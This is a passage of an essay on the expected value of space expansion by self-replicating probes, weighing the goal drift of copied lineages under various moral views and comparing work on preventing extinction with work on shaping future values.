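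The commenter suggested that the people who pay for the probes might cause suffering too, because their private utopias could include conscious characters who suffer, for example in violent games or simulations of wildlife. The commenter had found most people indifferent to such indirect harm. Shulman, who assumed that minds descended from humans would be in charge, replied that people like to create happiness when it takes few resources and to make up for apparent sins, as they do when they buy carbon offsets or Catholic indulgences.

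Such offsets could require few resources because the happiness would come from minds designed for it, whereas nobody would have designed the entertainment to cause as much suffering as possible. With w at 1,000 and m at −1, devoting one part in 1,001 of the resources to happiness would offset the suffering in the rest. Shulman thought that a passionate minority could do this for everyone. He also expected concern about cruelty to keep growing, and suggested that simulations could use programs that enjoyed acting as if they were in pain. These are reasons to expect good results from human-descended owners with mixed motives, but not from Locusts, because they all depend on somebody caring.

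### Different moral views

A total utilitarian adds up the happiness and suffering of everyone who ever lives, so the formula for V applies as it stands. With the numbers in the first example, a universe in which suffering probes hold 99.8% of the resources is better than an empty one, because the intense happiness in the remaining 0.2% outweighs the probes' suffering. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept.

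People who consider suffering more important than happiness would multiply the negative terms by some factor n. To estimate n, Gottlieb borrows a method from the researcher David Althaus, who asks how many people a utopia would need to contain for you to create it if 100 other people in it suffered extremely. The larger your number, the more weight you give to suffering. If that weight is higher than the ratio of good to bad that you expect in the future, you should expect the future to be bad overall.

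In the first example, the share that faithful lineages need becomes n / (1,000 + n). At n = 10 they need 1% of the universe, and at n = 1,000 they need half. Allowing for uncertainty between moral views, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. On that estimate, faithful lineages would still need 1% or less.

Stronger views make w irrelevant. Some people think only suffering counts, so no amount of happiness could make a universe better than an empty one. Others think happiness counts but cannot make up for suffering beyond a certain intensity. If variants caused suffering that bad, no value of f would be high enough. People with either view could still prefer faithful lineages to variants that would cause more suffering, but they would have little reason to want a large expansion.

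Unfeeling variants matter much less on two other views that Gottlieb discusses. On the first, a world is as good as the average welfare of its inhabitants. Machines without experience do not lower that average, so a faithful lineage that kept 0.1% of the universe would do as well as one that kept all of it. But a great many slightly unhappy control programs could lower it, even if they used few resources. On the second, the strict person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, so people who never exist lose nothing when variants take the systems they would have lived in. Gottlieb considers a moderate version more plausible, in which an extra good life counts for something but for less than helping people who already exist. On conservative assumptions he expects at least 10^15 future people, so even a small weight on each of their lives adds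 up to an enormous total.

Some people also value things that have no experiences. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell writes that microbes have at least as much intrinsic worth as any other species. Gottlieb rejects this because Cockell names no property that would give microbes such worth. Gottlieb also doubts that a lifeless planet could have a right to stay untouched, but thinks it would be grotesque to build a giant roller coaster around Olympus Mons, a volcano on Mars. Someone who valued untouched planets for their own sake would set m below zero for unfeeling Locusts that dismantled them. They would also have to lower w, since a lineage that filled every system with happy people would leave few planets untouched.

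### When the average share misleads

The error rate, the selection advantage and the number of generations are all uncertain, so f is better treated as a range than as one number. As an illustration, suppose the selection advantage is equally likely to be one in a trillion, 1% or 5%, the error rate is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10^15, and the expansion is equally likely to take three generations or 1,000. That makes 12 equally likely cases. The table gives the faithful share in each, using the simple formula for the ratio of variants to faithful agents, which ignores space and defence.

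| Selection advantage | 3 generations, either error rate | 1,000 generations, error rate of one in a million | 1,000 generations, error rate of one in 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a trillion | practically all | 99.9% | practically all |
| 1% | practically all | 32% | practically all |
| 5% | practically all | practically none | practically none |

The faithful lineage's share averages 78% over the 12 cases, but it is not close to 78% in any single case. The lineage keeps almost everything in nine cases and loses almost everything in two. Outcomes cluster at these extremes because selection compounds, so the share is close to half only within a narrow band of conditions. Intermediate shares should be more common on a front that advances in short hops, because the expansion may end when a variant's sector covers a third of the front.

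If w, m and c are the same in every case, the average share gives the correct expected value, because V changes in proportion to f. With w at 1,000, m at −1 and c at zero, V averages about 777. But two of the 12 cases have a slightly negative total, which would matter to someone who cared more about avoiding a bad universe than about the average.

In practice c is likely to depend on f, because a lineage that holds everything has nobody to fight, while two lineages that each hold half the universe may fight for a long time. Suppose that w is 1,000, m is zero, and the faithful lineage's average share is 50%. An even chance of holding everything or nothing is worth 500 on average. A certain even split is also worth 500 if it is peaceful, but only 300 if war destroys 40% of the faithful half.

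The value of w may also vary with f. A civilisation careful enough to keep its copies faithful may also have thought harder about what makes a life good. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with a share of 90% and a w of 1,000, the other with a share of 10% and a w of 100. If variants contribute nothing, the expected value is 455, but multiplying the average share by the average w gives only 275.

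Averages are an especially poor guide to what a civilisation should change. Cutting the error rate by a factor of a thousand would rescue the case with a 32% share but not the two lost cases, so the average share would rise only from 78% to 83%. Limiting the expansion to three generations would raise the average to almost 100%.

With few probes, the faithful lineage would probably end up in control in the case with a 5% advantage and an error rate of one in 10^15, because a variant might never arise.

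### Published estimates of the future's value

Researchers estimating the value of humanity's future have mostly asked what our descendants will want, not how the goals of their probes might evolve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss selection in an appendix, where they accept that altruism may have evolved because it helped our ancestors cooperate, and that a sufficiently rational agent could cooperate for selfish reasons. Competition might therefore eliminate concern for others.

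Brauner and Grosse-Holz weigh this against Paul Christiano's argument that selection favours patience over selfishness, because an agent that cares about the distant future will gather resources and resist selfish rivals in order to do good later. They add Shulman's point that such agents would be only very slightly slower to expand, and they note that future generations might coordinate to stop the selection. The researcher Brian Tomasik doubts the argument about patience, noting that humane values have only mild control over today's world. Patience also doesn't imply kindness, since a machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible in a billion years would be just as patient. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that concern for others could end up anywhere from absent to stronger than it is today.

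They judge that space colonisation by humanity's descendants has a positive expected value on most views that care about welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. They argue that agents in good futures would deliberately use many resources to create value, while agents in bad futures would mostly pursue things we consider neutral, so their judgement does not rely on most futures being good. In the model, this means that w is large and m is close to zero.

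They illustrate the role of moral views with invented payoffs. On a view that values both creating happiness and preventing suffering, a future under good agents is worth 100 and one under indifferent agents −5. On a view that focuses on preventing suffering, the values are −10 and −100. If we take these payoffs as w and m and set c to zero, the expected value is positive on the first view only if good agents hold more than about 5% of the resources. On the second view, it is negative whatever share they hold.

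Good agents who came to accept the second view could decide not to expand, which would replace their −10 with zero. If all four cases are equally likely, this option raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25. The −100 remains, because indifferent agents would expand anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore consider the value of leaving the decision to our descendants fairly small. For probes it is smaller still, because once many independent lineages have left, nobody who later changes their mind can recall them all.

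They also suggest that people who care mainly about suffering might support expansion because it could relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. They guess that there is a 20% chance the universe already contains beings we would care about, and that altruistic agents would then devote a quarter of their efforts to helping them. They also guess that agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to opposite ones. On these figures, expansion relieves about twice as much disvalue as it creates. If the ratio of altruistic to opposite resources were 10 to 1, expansion would create about twice as much disvalue as it relieved.

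Sentience Institute points out that the case for prioritizing extinction prevention depends on human survival and expansion having a highly positive expected value. It has collected many arguments on both sides of whether they do. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* responds to Brauner and Grosse-Holz by setting out the main uncertainties.

MacAskill puts humanity's chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century above 80%, but expects that the future, if we do avoid it, will be less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. At exactly 80% and 10%, removing all the risk would gain 2% of the value of the best future, while achieving the best future whenever we survive would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. If the chance of survival were 99% and the expected future only 1% as good as the best, the second gain would be about 9,800 times the first.

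His 10% covers every way a surviving civilisation could fall short, including moral mistakes that all its copies share. In the model, a future could reach 10% because faithful lineages held everything and used it poorly, or because they held only a tenth and used it excellently. Preventing variants would help only in the second case.

### Preventing extinction or shaping what expands

A civilisation can raise the expected value of the universe by increasing S, its chance of surviving to launch probes, or by improving what the probes do. If m and c are zero and the universe stays empty after extinction, the expected value is S·f·w. Raising S by one percentage point then adds f·w/100, while raising f by one point adds S·w/100, so a point of f is worth more whenever S is larger than f. With an 80% chance of survival and an expected faithful share of 50%, a point of f is worth 1.6 times as much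 as a point of S. Whether S or f deserves more effort also depends on how hard each point is to gain.

MacAskill, crediting the economist Philip Trammell, gives a reason to value survival slightly less than this calculation suggests. A world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than average to be badly coordinated. Such a world also seems more likely to send out rival probes with different goals, and so to have a low f.

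On the other hand, preventing extinction is a clearer task than improving the distant future. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his own emphasis and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. Brauner and Grosse-Holz emphasise survival more, because specific threats are present now and preventing extinction makes a difference for millions of years. They add that much of the work to prevent extinction also promotes peace and coordination. That could raise f, since a coordinated civilisation would find it easier to agree on its probes' goals before launch.

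Work on the probes' goals is worthwhile only if people can predictably influence the far future. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that several events that could happen within our lifetimes would have predictable and extremely lasting effects. These events include the creation of AI-enforced institutions, the first immortal beings and widespread space settlement. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes such moments, when values or a distribution of power may become effectively permanent, as opportunities to do more good than preventing extinction would.

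Who receives the first star systems could matter especially. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out that if settlers can easily defend them, the original distribution could in principle last indefinitely. Trade or gifts might change it, but the result would still depend heavily on who started with what. The contest could even be over before any probe leaves the solar system. According to *How to make the future better*, another essay in MacAskill's series, resources in the solar system could give a country or company a billion times the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. It could then outgrow every rival without fighting. The essay suggests we might want to delay large-scale settlement and mining in space to keep our options open.

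Tomasik (2013), in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, reaches a similar priority from a different starting point. He has mixed feelings about preventing extinction because he fears that space colonisation would cause astronomical suffering. But he writes that even if he favoured preventing extinction, he would expect more value from persuading people to want a universe full of happiness, because fewer people work on that and values seem easier to change than the chance of extinction.

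Someone who expects human expansion to be bad might still want humanity to survive if the alternative is worse. Suppose they value human expansion at −10 and expansion by aliens, or by a later species from Earth, at −20. If there is a 60% chance that others would expand in our place, extinction has an expected value of −12, so preventing it raises the expected value by 2. In general, this argument requires expansion by others to be worse than ours by a factor greater than one divided by the probability that they expand. Later arrivals would also reach less of the universe, which weakens the argument. The critic who finds value harder to create than suffering nevertheless opposes any attempt to make extinction more likely. Such an attempt would discredit the effort to reduce suffering, betray people with other values, and might cause a lesser catastrophe that left the survivors with worse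 values.

Settling space is a proposed protection against extinction, so survival and faithful copying can conflict. Gottlieb explains that a disaster must reach every settlement to end humanity, and distant settlements are less likely to suffer the same disaster. Distance also makes it harder for them to keep the same goals. Suppose early colonies raised the chance of survival from 80% to 84% but lowered the expected faithful share from 50% to 47%. Their product would fall from 40% to 39.5%, so the civilisation would have done slightly better to stay at home until it could launch more reliable probes.
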